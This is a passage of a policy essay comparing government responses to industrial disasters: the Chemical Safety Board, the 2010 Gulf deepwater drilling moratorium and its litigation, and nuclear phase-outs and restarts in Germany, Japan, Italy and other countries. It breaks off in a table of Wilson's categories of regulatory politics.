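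Other counts are less encouraging. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, includes a report that hazardous releases causing injury or death rose by nearly 50% in recent years. EPA's figures cover only listed substances at registered plants, so both trends could be real.

Two fatal accidents in the spring of 2026 kept the subject in the news. In April, a leak killed two workers at the Ames Goldsmith plant in Kanawha County, West Virginia, the same county as Institute. On May 26, a tank holding hundreds of thousands of gallons of chemicals burst at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. An inspection contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months earlier, according to Scripps News' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before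 deadly failure* (2026). One victim's daughter said her father had been trying to leave the job over safety concerns, according to Ludwig's *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (2026).

EPA had proposed its weaker rule in February, before either accident. Besides the changes on safer technology, it would reduce outside audits and remove the map from a public search tool for hazardous plants. EPA expects companies to save about $235 million a year or slightly more. The Chemical Safety Board called the plan "a significant step backwards," according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. The rule was still a proposal in August, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

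The Trump administration also wants to abolish the Board, which has fewer than 50 employees. CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* asks for $0, in line with the president's budget. The White House says the Board duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA. But the senators who designed it in 1989 thought agencies looking for violations would overlook other causes, and Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, makes the same point today.

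Congress has so far sided with the Board. In January 2026 it approved $14 million to fund the Board through September, by 397–28 in the House and 82–15 in the Senate, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026). TribLive reports that chemical firms, trade groups and unions support the Board. Companies can decline an investigator's advice, so they have less to fear from one than from a regulator.

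In October 2026, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board announced that the Ohio paint and resin maker Yenkin-Majestic had not acted on the Board's recommendations after a fatal explosion in 2021. The company had ignored several letters, including one sent after it pleaded guilty to a federal crime over the explosion, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026).

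## The Gulf of Mexico drilling moratorium of 2010

After an oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling across the Gulf while it wrote new rules. Governments had responded to Bhopal differently, writing rules for chemical plants that kept running.

On April 20, 2010, a blowout, an uncontrolled rush of oil and gas up a well, caused an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig drilling for BP about 50 miles off Louisiana. The explosion killed 11 crew members and injured 17. The wellhead lay nearly a mile underwater, and BP stopped the flow only on July 15, after earlier attempts had failed. By then three to five million barrels had escaped, depending on the estimate, which made the spill the largest in American history. At one point the government closed more than a third of the Gulf's federal waters to fishing.

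### What the order stopped

On May 28, while the oil was still flowing, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended new drilling for six months in water deeper than 500 feet. The order stopped 33 rigs and froze new permits, while the Gulf's roughly 3,600 oil and gas structures kept working. BP could keep drilling the relief wells it needed to seal the leaking one. In *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), federal economists put the offshore workforce at 80,000, with fewer than 10,000 on the affected rigs.

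The 500-foot line roughly separated two kinds of rig. In shallow water, crews can use rigs that stand on the seabed and keep the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, at the surface where people can reach it. Deeper water requires floating rigs, whose preventers usually sit on the seabed. A well is also more likely to blow out while a crew is drilling it, often into rock whose pressure nobody has measured, than after engineers have lined and capped it.

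The law would have let Salazar stop production too. But the Gulf supplied 31% of the country's oil, and closing its wells would have removed that supply at once. A halt to drilling only delays future production. The federal economists expected it to cut output by about 82,000 barrels a day in 2011, or 1.5% of American production and less than 0.1% of world demand. They expected no discernible effect on the oil price, so motorists had little reason to notice the moratorium.

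### The Hornbeck case

The first companies to challenge the moratorium in court were suppliers to the drilling industry. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply boats for deepwater rigs, sued on June 7, and other boat owners and shipyards soon joined. Together the plaintiffs employed more than 11,875 people. Oil companies with idle rigs still had their leases and oil, but boat owners lost the season's income when their customers stopped drilling.

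On June 22, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium. American courts can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency hasn't connected the facts it found to the choice it made. Feldman's opinion in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010) identifies several gaps:

- The department's safety report dealt with the Deepwater Horizon and did not analyze the dangers of the other 33 rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion.
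- The report never mentioned a depth of 500 feet and treated 1,000 feet as the point where drilling became much riskier.
- Nobody had explained how long the new safety measures would take, or why the halt should last six months.
- Salazar had apparently not considered narrower options, such as suspending each rig until it met the new rules.

The report's summary also implied that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium. The draft they reviewed proposed halting only exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water, and eight of them publicly rejected the broader moratorium.

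Feldman asked whether all airplanes were a danger because one was. David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice, also compared rigs to airplanes, but to defend the moratorium. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, he argued that after a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew why. Rigs are less alike than aircraft of one type, which favors Feldman's view. But in one test the government cited, the blades that are supposed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well failed on three of six rigs. And while BP was struggling to plug its well, no company had a proven way to stop a similar blowout at that depth.

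The government had a stronger argument, which its first order did not make clearly. The spill was using all the available cleanup and containment equipment, so none would have been left for a second blowout. That danger did not depend on how well any particular rig was run. Feldman mentioned the point only briefly, calling the department's statement that its resources were strained a disturbing admission.

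Feldman's ruling concerned the quality of the government's explanation, so Salazar could try again with a better one. The ruling also drew accusations of bias. Feldman disclosed that he had sold Exxon shares that morning, and environmental groups asked for his removal, but he kept the case.

### The second order and the slow return of permits

The injunction did not restart drilling. Few companies would have risked starting a well they might have to abandon within weeks, because Salazar immediately announced that he would issue a new order and a large floating rig cost about $720,000 a day to lease and run. On July 8 an appeals court refused to suspend the injunction, partly because the government had not shown that anyone was about to drill.

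Salazar issued his second order on July 12. It defined the halted work by the type of blowout preventer instead of by depth. Mason (2010), in *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium*, pointed out that the halt now covered all floating facilities. The order kept the original end date of November 30 but gave three reasons for the pause: the need for time to improve safety, the need for time to develop ways of containing a deepwater blowout, and the shortage of response equipment. Unlike the first order, it allowed Salazar to lift the halt early if the department resolved all three.

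The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit then declined to rule on the first injunction because the order that injunction had blocked no longer existed. Feldman held the department in contempt in February 2011 for reimposing the moratorium, and the appeals court reversed him in 2012. The courts never settled whether a moratorium this broad would have been lawful if the department had explained it well.

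On October 12 Salazar lifted the suspension, seven weeks early. Two weeks before, the department had issued new rules on well casing, cementing, blowout preventers and worker training, which companies had to meet before they could get a permit. For deepwater wells they also had to show that they could contain a blowout, which none could do at first. Exxon and three other oil companies were building a system to cap a leaking deepwater well and collect its oil, and a contractor, Helix, was adapting equipment used on BP's well.

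Noble Energy received the first permit to resume deepwater drilling on February 28, 2011, nine months after Salazar's first order. Opponents called the delay after the moratorium a "permitorium," and it lasted as long as the moratorium had. It resulted from a safety rule that few people in the industry could openly oppose, because that would have meant arguing for drilling wells they had no way to plug.

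Gulf oil output fell from about 1.55 million barrels a day in 2010 to 1.32 million in 2011, nearly three times the drop federal economists had expected. Older wells were declining anyway, but the economists had also assumed that companies would get permits as soon as the moratorium ended.

### Forecasts of lost jobs

During the dispute, both sides produced estimates of how many jobs the Gulf Coast would lose.

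| Source of the estimate | Jobs lost |
|---|---|
| Louisiana Mid-Continent Oil and Gas Association | 30,000–46,000 |
| Dismukes, Louisiana State University | 35,000 |
| Interior Department, preliminary | 23,000 |
| Mason, September 2010 | 19,536 |
| Federal economists, September 2010 | 8,000–12,000 |
| Mason, July 2010 | 8,000 |

According to the Pelican Institute's *New Study Demonstrates Severity of Moratorium Impact*, Joseph Mason, a finance professor at Louisiana State University, wrote his July forecast for the American Energy Alliance, a pro-drilling advocacy group. He also warned that a permanent ban could eliminate more than 400,000 jobs nationwide. He made his higher September estimate in reply to the federal economists, and API, the oil industry's main trade group, publicized it in *New Study* (2010).

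The two September estimates are closer than they look. The federal economists calculated that drilling companies would spend $1.8 billion less over six months and divided this by $92,136, the amount of spending they thought supported one job. The result is 19,536 jobs, the same as Mason's figure. They then counted only 40 to 60% of these jobs, because employers keep skilled workers through a short pause and because BP was spending heavily on the cleanup. Mason seems to have left out this discount. The economists admitted that they did not know how large it should be.

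Early evidence gave some reason to discount predictions of job losses. By September 10, 41 of the Gulf's 46 deepwater rigs were still there, and contractors had kept most of their crews. Only 820 people in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas were claiming unemployment benefits that they linked to the moratorium. The economist Joseph Aldy later found that employment and wages had risen in the most oil-dependent parts of Louisiana, as he explains in Resources for the Future's *What Did the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling Moratorium Mean for the Workforce?* Aldy measured the combined effect of the spill, the moratorium and the cleanup, so billions of dollars of cleanup work may have hidden losses from the moratorium.

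Those losses fell mainly on small suppliers. Oil companies kept paying to lease idle rigs, which kept many crews employed, but they almost stopped buying supplies and services. BP set up a $100 million fund for rig workers, but it did not help suppliers such as boat owners who had no cargo to carry. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that BP did not owe businesses for losses that the moratorium caused.

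### Louisiana and its neighbors

The oil industry employed about 58,000 Louisiana residents and supported another 260,000 jobs, together about 17% of the state's total. Louisiana's leaders fought the halt even though the state's beaches and fisheries were among the worst hit by the spill. Governor Bobby Jindal, a Republican, wrote to President Obama opposing it and backed the Hornbeck suit. U.S. Senator Mary Landrieu, a Democrat, held up Obama's choice for budget director for nearly two months to get the moratorium lifted and drilling permits moving. As chair of the Senate small business committee, she also held three hearings on the moratorium. Dozens of business owners and local economists testified at the first two, and the administration presented its own analysis at the third. According to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, a chapter from the national commission on the spill, copied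 by the drilling trade group IADC, state officials complained with some justice that the administration had studied the economic cost only after imposing the halt.

Politicians in places with less drilling reacted differently. California's governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, withdrew his support for new drilling off his state. Florida's governor, Charlie Crist, wanted a constitutional ban on drilling in state waters, where no drilling was taking place. The legislature refused to consider it in July 2010, but voters approved such a ban in 2018. In December 2010 Salazar dropped plans, announced three weeks before the explosion, to open areas off Florida and the Atlantic coast. The longest-lasting restrictions therefore covered waters with no drilling industry, while drilling resumed in the western and central Gulf.

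### New regulators and new rules

The old regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had leased the seabed, collected royalties and enforced safety, so the same agency raised revenue from drilling and policed it. To separate these roles, Salazar ordered its break-up in May 2010. By late 2011 three bodies had taken over its work: the Office of Natural Resources Revenue for royalties, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management for leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) for safety. Congress had moved mine inspectors out of the Interior Department in 1977 for a similar reason.

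Congress did much less this time. The House narrowly passed an offshore safety bill in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it. The reforms therefore rested mostly on orders and regulations, which a later administration could change without Congress.

BSEE did not complete its main rule on blowout preventers and well control until April 2016, six years after the explosion. The rule strengthened requirements for well design and cementing and introduced real-time monitoring of wells. In 2019 the first Trump administration revised 68 of its 342 provisions and left the rest unchanged, according to the Interior Department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations*. By then BSEE had reportedly granted some 1,700 waivers from the 2016 rule. In 2023, under President Biden, BSEE acknowledged that the 2019 version had "weakened certain safety provisions" and reversed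 some of the changes.

In February 2026 the second Trump administration proposed to loosen the rule again. The changes described in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* are modest. Companies would have 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer, and would no longer have to send BSEE their outside inspectors' qualifications unless asked. In August the administration also proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). No blowout on the scale of the 2010 one has happened in American waters since, but such accidents are too rare for this to prove that the rules work.

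The administration went further in undoing the break-up on July 10, 2026, when Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. His order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, kept royalty collection separate and left the safety rules in force. Burgum argued that the two bureaus had duplicated each other's management, and that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed operators' failures, not the old regulator's structure. The companies made the fatal mistakes, but the national commission had also criticized the regulator and recommended an independent safety agency.

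Former investigators warned that the merger could weaken oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*), and senior Democrats in Congress asked for an inquiry. In August the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced that he was moving to Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Halliburton had cemented the well that blew out in 2010.

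Drilling is also set to expand. In July 2026 the government offered more than 80 million acres of the Gulf for lease, according to Offshore Engineer's *BOEM Advances Third US Gulf Lease Sale* (2026). In *Offshore Oil and Gas* (December 2026), the GAO, Congress's auditor, calls on the Interior Department to do more to ensure that the industry is prepared for a spill.

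## Nuclear power and the countries that gave it up

Italy and Germany closed all their reactors after nuclear accidents in other countries, and neither has reopened one. Oil companies, by contrast, had permission to drill in deep water again ten months after the Gulf spill. Nuclear power is the main exception to the pattern of safety rules rather than bans in mining, cars and aviation. It also allows a fairer comparison, because many countries had reactors when the same accidents happened, and their governments reacted very differently.

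### Three accidents

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, cooling water escaped, and part of the reactor core melted. The building held in most of the radioactivity, and researchers have found no deaths from it. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) notes that the same kind of valve had failed 18 months earlier at another American plant. Engineers there asked for a warning to go to similar plants, but it got lost in the bureaucracy.

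On April 26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it spun down. They had let the reactor fall to an unstable low power and pulled out nearly all the control rods, which slow the reaction. The cooling water began to boil, and in this Soviet design steam speeds up the reaction. The reactor exploded, and its graphite burned for ten days with no containment building around it. Soviet engineers had known about a dangerous flaw in the control rods since 1983.

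The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, shut down as designed when an earthquake struck on March 11, 2011. But reactors keep producing heat after they shut down, and about an hour later a 14-meter wave flooded the generators that powered the cooling. Three cores melted. The plant released less than a third as much radioactivity as Chernobyl. Stress and interrupted medical care during the evacuation contributed to more than 2,000 deaths, far more than anyone attributes to radiation.

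### Planned reactors, new building and working reactors

"Giving up nuclear power" can mean dropping plans, stopping new construction or closing reactors that work, and the costs are very different.

Dropping plans for new reactors is the cheapest way to give up nuclear power. American utilities cancelled nearly 100 reactor orders after Three Mile Island, though Congress passed no ban. They were also responding to slower growth in electricity demand and to high inflation and interest rates, and reactor construction starts worldwide had been falling since 1977. Finland shelved a planned reactor after Chernobyl but began building one in 2005.

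Stopping new construction usually takes a law, but it doesn't close any existing power stations. In September 1990, Swiss voters accepted a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants and rejected a proposal to phase out the existing ones.

Closing working reactors costs the most, and few governments have done it. Italy, Lithuania, Germany and Taiwan have closed all of theirs.

Csereklyei measured how nuclear accidents affected reactor construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. Only Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide, and in some regions the effect wore off after ten to thirty years. Countries that had already invested in reactors tended to keep building them. The data exclude plants that American utilities abandoned half-built after Three Mile Island, which may hide part of that accident's effect. Csereklyei cites an earlier analysis that did find an effect from that accident.

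### Does a small share predict a phase-out?

If reliance alone determined which countries gave up nuclear power, they would have been the ones that got the smallest share of their electricity from reactors. The table gives approximate shares for the years before Chernobyl and Fukushima.

| Country | Share in 1985 | Share in 2010 | What the country did |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 65% | 74% | Kept its reactors |
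| Belgium | 60% | 51% | Passed a phase-out law in 2003, repealed it in 2025 |
| Sweden | 42% | 38% | Decided in 1980 to phase out by 2010; six of 12 reactors still run |
| Switzerland | 40% | 38% | Voted in 2017 to ban new plants; four reactors still run |
| Germany (West Germany in 1985) | 31% | about 25% | Closed its last reactors in 2023 |
| Japan | 23% | 29% | Had every reactor offline in 2012; has restarted 15 |
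| Britain | 19% | 16% | Kept nuclear power |
| United States | 16% | 20% | Kept nuclear power |
| Italy | 4% | 0% | Closed its last reactors in 1990 |

Before Three Mile Island, reactors supplied about an eighth of American electricity and about a quarter of Sweden's. Sweden held its referendum on nuclear power the year after the accident.

Italy fits the prediction. It had four reactors, one of them idle since 1978, and could make up the loss with oil, gas and imported electricity, much of it from French reactors. But Britain and the United States kept their reactors even though they relied on them less than Germany did.

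Lithuania is an even worse fit. It got about 70% of its electricity from two reactors of the Chernobyl type, and closed them in 2004 and 2009 because the European Union had made that a condition of membership. The EU paid much of the cost of closing them. Lithuania had exported some of the plant's output, but after the closures it imported most of its electricity. The closures were a ban on a highly entrenched technology, although the pressure for them came from outside.

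Ukraine, where the Chernobyl disaster happened, had less choice. It kept the plant's undamaged reactors running, the last of them until December 2000. Its parliament imposed a moratorium on new reactors in 1990 but lifted it in 1993, when the country was desperately short of energy.

Nuclear power's share of a country's electricity is a better guide to whether the government carries out a phase-out than to whether it announces one. Sweden had six working reactors when it decided to abandon nuclear power and 12 five years later, because it finished the ones it was building. Belgium set closing dates by law, but later governments postponed them for some reactors. Both countries relied heavily on nuclear power, and a distant deadline let politicians promise to end it without having to replace it.

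### Four industries before the accidents

Dei and colleagues look for the explanation in the condition of each country's nuclear industry before the accident. They chose France, Britain, Germany and Italy because all four had invested in reactors and were broadly similar in wealth and location. They sorted material from 266 journal articles, official reports, news stories and other documents by theme, then listed 21 factors that had strengthened or weakened the industry. Experts refined the list in two workshops of 12 and 18 people. The factors include skilled workers, grid capacity, waste storage and public opinion, but political support, media support and public money came up especially often.

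When the oil crisis began in 1973, France and Italy depended on oil to a similar degree, 69% and 75%, so both had reason to build reactors. The French government controlled the national utility, could finance construction and settled on standard designs, while Italy's fragmented governments spent years deliberating. When Chernobyl exploded, nuclear power therefore supplied most of France's electricity, but Italy's nuclear industry was barely established.

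France, Britain and Italy responded differently to the Chernobyl accident. French officials blamed Soviet mismanagement and said such an accident could not happen in France. In Britain, both main parties supported nuclear power, and the government later rescued the privatized operator, British Energy, at a cost of over £10 billion. Italian politicians followed public opinion when it turned against nuclear power. Dei and colleagues conclude that an accident does lasting damage to an industry that is already weak, but much less to a strong one.

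This explanation is plausible but hard to test. The list comes from the same four histories it is supposed to explain, and the factors have no weights, so nobody could have used it in 1985 to predict which country would give up nuclear power. Euratom, the EU's nuclear research program, also funded the research, which tends to treat opposition as fear. The research attributes part of the German phase-out to direct democracy, but Germany's parliament made that decision without a national referendum.

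The contrast between countries that gave up nuclear power and those that kept it is also less sharp than it looks. Britain has started and finished only one reactor since Chernobyl. France passed a law in 2015 to cut nuclear power's share of its electricity to half by 2025, then postponed the target and dropped it in 2023.

### Why Germany closed its reactors

Germany is the hard case because it gave up a mature industry. Reactors supplied about a quarter of its electricity in 2010 (estimates range from 22 to 28%, depending on which generators are counted). Csereklyei's figure of 18% matches 2011, after the first closures.

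In 1975 local farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in West Germany near the French border, and the utility never built the reactor. The Greens, a party that grew partly out of such protests, entered the national parliament in 1983. After Chernobyl the Social Democrats, one of the two largest parties, also supported a phase-out. Germany connected its last new reactor to the grid in 1989.

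Germany's Social Democrats and Greens took power together in 1998. They reached an agreement with the utilities in June 2000 and wrote it into law in 2002. The law banned new plants and gave each existing reactor a fixed amount of electricity to produce before it had to close, based on a working life of about 32 years. Utilities could transfer these allowances between reactors. The terms let them recover most of their investment, which helps explain why they signed.

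In late 2010 Angela Merkel's conservative government extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of 12 years. Three days after the tsunami in Japan, it suspended the extension for three months and told the seven oldest reactors to shut down. An eighth was already offline. About 200,000 people marched against nuclear power, according to *Nuclear Power's Future in Japan and Abroad* (2011), a post on a forum for social scientists who study Japan. Merkel's party then lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. On June 30, parliament voted by 513 to 79 to keep the eight reactors closed and shut the other nine by the end of 2022.

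Germany's moratorium became a ban, and none of the eight reactors restarted. But the final shutdown date was close to what the 2002 law had implied, so Fukushima mostly undid an extension that was a few months old. McCauley, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Energy Justice and Policy Change*, treat Chernobyl as the turning point in German policy and also cite the rise of small energy companies. Meyer and Schoen (2015) used voter surveys to study Merkel's reversal and concluded that it probably won her coalition no new votes but kept it from losing some.

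Germany could give up nuclear power because it had other sources of electricity. It had large coal plants, connections to its neighbors' grids, and a renewable industry that the same Social Democrat and Green coalition had subsidized since 2000. Renewables' share of electricity rose from about 6% that year to 17% in 2010 and about half by 2023. Kharecha and Sato report in State of the Planet, a Columbia University climate news site, that burning more fossil fuel raised emissions in Germany and Japan for three years after Fukushima. Fossil-fuel generation then fell as renewables grew.

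In 2021 the German government agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation for their losses from the closures. When Russia cut its gas deliveries in 2022, Germany kept its last three reactors running for an extra three and a half months but ordered no new fuel.

### Which political systems changed course

A 2018 study combined a statistical comparison of 90 countries with case studies of Germany and Japan to look for political causes of changes in nuclear policy after Fukushima. Countries with open media and stable politics were more likely to change their policy, while those where citizens had a stronger voice and could better hold their governments to account were less likely to.

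That second result is odd, because one would expect voters to be able to force a change. But the opposite signs may not mean much, because open media and a strong political voice usually go together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. Only about 30 countries had working reactors in 2011, so most of the 90 had no plants to close and could only change their plans.

*The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2018) compared 12 democracies over the two years after the accident. Policy was more likely to change where intense protest matched public opinion and had the backing of major parties. Protest was more likely where opponents could build on existing organizations and debate. Germany met all these conditions in 2011. *Abrupt Changes in Nuclear Power Development* (Mattsson, 2014), an undergraduate thesis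 comparing Germany with France and Japan, also found that accidents had lasting effects where national parties had contested nuclear power, and that centralized governments and countries worried about imported energy were less likely to change course permanently.

### Japan's reactors since 2011

Japan's reactors shut down faster than Germany's, though no law closed them. Japanese reactors must stop for inspection roughly every 13 months, and after the Fukushima accident the national government and local governors were unwilling to let them restart. By May 2012 all 54 were offline. Two ran for about a year from that summer to avoid power shortages around Osaka, and then Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015. This was in effect a moratorium with no set end date and, at first, no clear condition for ending it.

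Before the Fukushima accident, Japanese officials wanted nuclear power to supply half the country's energy by 2030, according to *The Fukushima Disaster Didn't Scare the World Off Nuclear Power* (Maizland, 2021). Japan has little fuel of its own and no power lines to other countries. After the accident, gas and oil plants ran harder, and homes and factories used less electricity. Imports of liquefied natural gas rose by about a quarter between 2010 and 2012, and in 2011 the country ran its first trade deficit in three decades. The government estimated the extra fuel cost at about 3.6 trillion yen (roughly $35 billion) in fiscal 2013, although high fuel prices and a weak yen inflated the figure.

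Protests in Tokyo had drawn fewer than 20,000 people by August 2011, but much larger crowds turned out the next summer. In September 2012 the government announced a goal of ending nuclear power in the 2030s. It lost an election that December, and its successor dropped the goal. Vivoda and Graetz describe how the industry and the utilities called for restarts amid warnings of economic devastation. Duffield (2015), in *Japanese Energy Policy after Fukushima Daiichi*, calls the outcome "nuclear ambivalence."

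Japan's old safety regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, a conflict of interest much like the one at the American offshore drilling agency. In September 2012 Japan replaced the regulator with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose rules, in force since July 2013, apply to old reactors as well as new ones. Utilities must reassess each plant's earthquake and tsunami risks and add defenses such as backup power. They have decided to scrap 21 of the 54 reactors, including all ten in Fukushima prefecture, often because upgrading an old unit would cost too much.

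Governors and courts can also delay a restart. The regulator has enforced its rules strictly. In 2020 two reactors at Sendai, in southern Japan, had to stop because their owner missed a deadline for anti-terrorism facilities. In 2024 the regulator refused to approve the restart of a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

Japan has restarted its reactors slowly. Nine had returned by 2021 and 15 by 2026, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). The fifteenth, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, restarted in January 2026 and was the first restarted by Tokyo Electric Power, which had run Fukushima Daiichi. In November the company delayed restarting a second reactor there after finding a construction problem (Paraskova, *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*, 2026).

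In January 2026 it came out that another utility, Chubu Electric, had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. In July the regulator said Chubu had tried to hide data after the investigation began. In September its president and chairman resigned, and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors.

Japan's government nevertheless wants more nuclear power, partly because it expects AI data centers to raise demand. In June, its industry ministry drafted a target of replacing up to five old reactors by the 2040s and 11 to 14 by the 2050s, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan proposes replacement of up to 14 nuclear reactors* (2026).

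### How long the bans have lasted

Most countries never banned nuclear power. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development* finds that safety requirements rose worldwide after 2011, while policies on nuclear power ranged from phase-out to expansion. China's nuclear capacity nearly quadrupled in the decade after the accident.

Several of the bans that did pass have since weakened:

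- **Sweden** allowed new reactors to replace old ones in 2010, thirty years after its referendum.
- **Belgium** repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, after closing several reactors under it and agreeing to run two others until 2035.
- **Switzerland's** parliament voted in June 2026 to lift the ban on new plants, which dates from 2018. Blackburn (2026), in *Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction of new nuclear plants*, reports that the Greens and other groups planned to force a referendum. Voters will have the last word, according to News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026).
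- **Italy's** Senate gave final approval in September 2026, by 81 to 51, to a law that prepares for new reactors.

Italian voters rejected nuclear power in 1987 and again in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, when a referendum stopped an earlier attempt to bring it back. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) cites a June 2026 survey in which about 55% supported next-generation plants. Support was strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. The government cites higher demand, climate targets and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as reasons to return to nuclear power. But the law authorizes no reactors, Italy still has no permanent site for its old nuclear waste, and energy analysts doubt that private investors will pay for the small reactors the government prefers.

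These reversals have improved the prospects of new reactors more than those of closed ones. Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025, days after its legislature changed the law to let reactors operate longer. That August, about three quarters of voters in a referendum supported restarting the plant, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Dei and colleagues report that polls in Germany in 2024 and 2025 showed majority support for returning to nuclear energy, but the owners have been dismantling the reactors.

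Armenia shut both of its reactors in 1989, after an earthquake killed about 25,000 people in the region and made the plant look unsafe, although it was not damaged. During the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan and Turkey closed their borders with Armenia, cutting off much of its fuel, and for several winters people had electricity for only a few hours a day. The government restarted one of the reactors in 1995, and it still runs.

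## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Armenia restarted a reactor because it was short of other electricity, while Germany could replace its reactors with coal, wind and imported power. The table below compares the six industries, using the accidents or scandal that most changed each industry's rules. It simplifies decades of history, and its figures for dependence are in different units, so they don't allow an exact ranking.

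| Industry | Dependence beforehand | Substitutes | Main victims | Separable cause? | What stopped, and for how long | Rules that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US coal mining, 1968–69 | Nearly half of electricity | Few in the short run | Workers | Yes, gas or dust in one mine | Dangerous mines or sections, until safe | Frequent inspections, mandatory fines, a dust limit |
| US cars, 1965–66 | About 90 million vehicles | Few outside large cities | Drivers, passengers and pedestrians | Only for a defect in one model | Sales of a defective model, until repair | Design standards and recalls |
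| Aviation (DC-10), 1979 | Over 300 million US passengers a year | Other aircraft types | Passengers | Yes, a cracked engine mount | One type, for 37 days | Repeated inspections, better stall warnings |
| Chemical plants (Bhopal), 1984 | High for chemicals in general, low for this plant | Other factories, and processes that stored no MIC | Neighbors | Partly, but the stored chemical was itself the danger | One plant, for good | Disclosure, hazard analysis, emergency plans |
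| Gulf drilling, 2010 | 31% of US oil | Wells already in production | Workers, then coastal businesses | Not when the halt began | New deepwater drilling, for four and a half months | Well-control rules, proof that a company could contain a blowout |
| Nuclear power, 1986 and 2011 | From 4% of electricity (Italy) to 65% (France) in 1985 | Coal, gas and imports, depending on the country | Mainly neighbors | Yes | All reactors in Italy and Germany, for good; all in Japan, with 15 back by 2026; none in most countries | Stricter requirements worldwide after 2011 |

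All six industries got stricter rules, and in each, some government also halted some activity. The halts differed in scope and length. Usually a halt covered one mine, model, plant or stage of the work, and customers could get what they needed elsewhere in the meantime. Only nuclear accidents led governments to close a whole national industry.

### Cost and substitutes

The cost of stopping explains the size of a halt better than anything else in the table. Some of the best evidence comes from outside the six industries, from fluorocarbons, which had both essential and inessential uses. In the 1970s scientists warned that these gases, found in many spray cans, might damage the ozone layer. The United States banned them in aerosols but not in refrigerators. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse 1988), a study of how American regulators handle dangerous technologies, explains that refrigerants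 at first seemed more essential than aerosols, and that later the danger seemed to shrink.

A technology can also be halted quickly when its users lose little. Morone and Woodhouse describe how the EPA let farmers spray lettuce and tomatoes with a pesticide called leptophos in 1974. Workers at the Texas factory that made it developed severe nervous disorders. After the press reported this, the EPA withdrew its approval and the factory stopped production, but farmers had plenty of other pesticides to use.

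Cheap substitutes make a ban possible, but a government also needs a reason to want one. Britain and the United States relied on nuclear power less than Germany did, yet they kept it. Lithuania relied on it far more, but closed its reactors because the European Union insisted.

Some of the pressure to restrict a product may come from companies that make a substitute, since they gain from the restriction. Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* describes how American fluorocarbon makers came to support the Montreal Protocol, the treaty restricting their own product, once they saw they could profit from it. These companies apparently also made the substitutes.

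Melnick calls such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers," a phrase the economist Bruce Yandle took from two groups that both like laws closing bars on Sundays. He stresses that the bootleggers are usually the junior partners, and the fluorocarbon makers joined late. German wind and solar companies may have played a similar supporting role in the nuclear phase-out, but the movement against nuclear power was older than their industry.

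### Organized losers

The political scientist James Q. Wilson's theory of when regulation passes sorts policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or are spread over many. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students to study regulatory agencies in the late 1970s because he doubted the fashionable view that industries simply capture their regulators. The examples below come mostly from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups.

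| Wilson's name | Benefits | Costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client politics | Concentrated | Spread out | The old Civil Aeronautics Board, which protected airlines from competition |
| Entrepreneurial politics | Spread out | Concentrated | Car safety standards |
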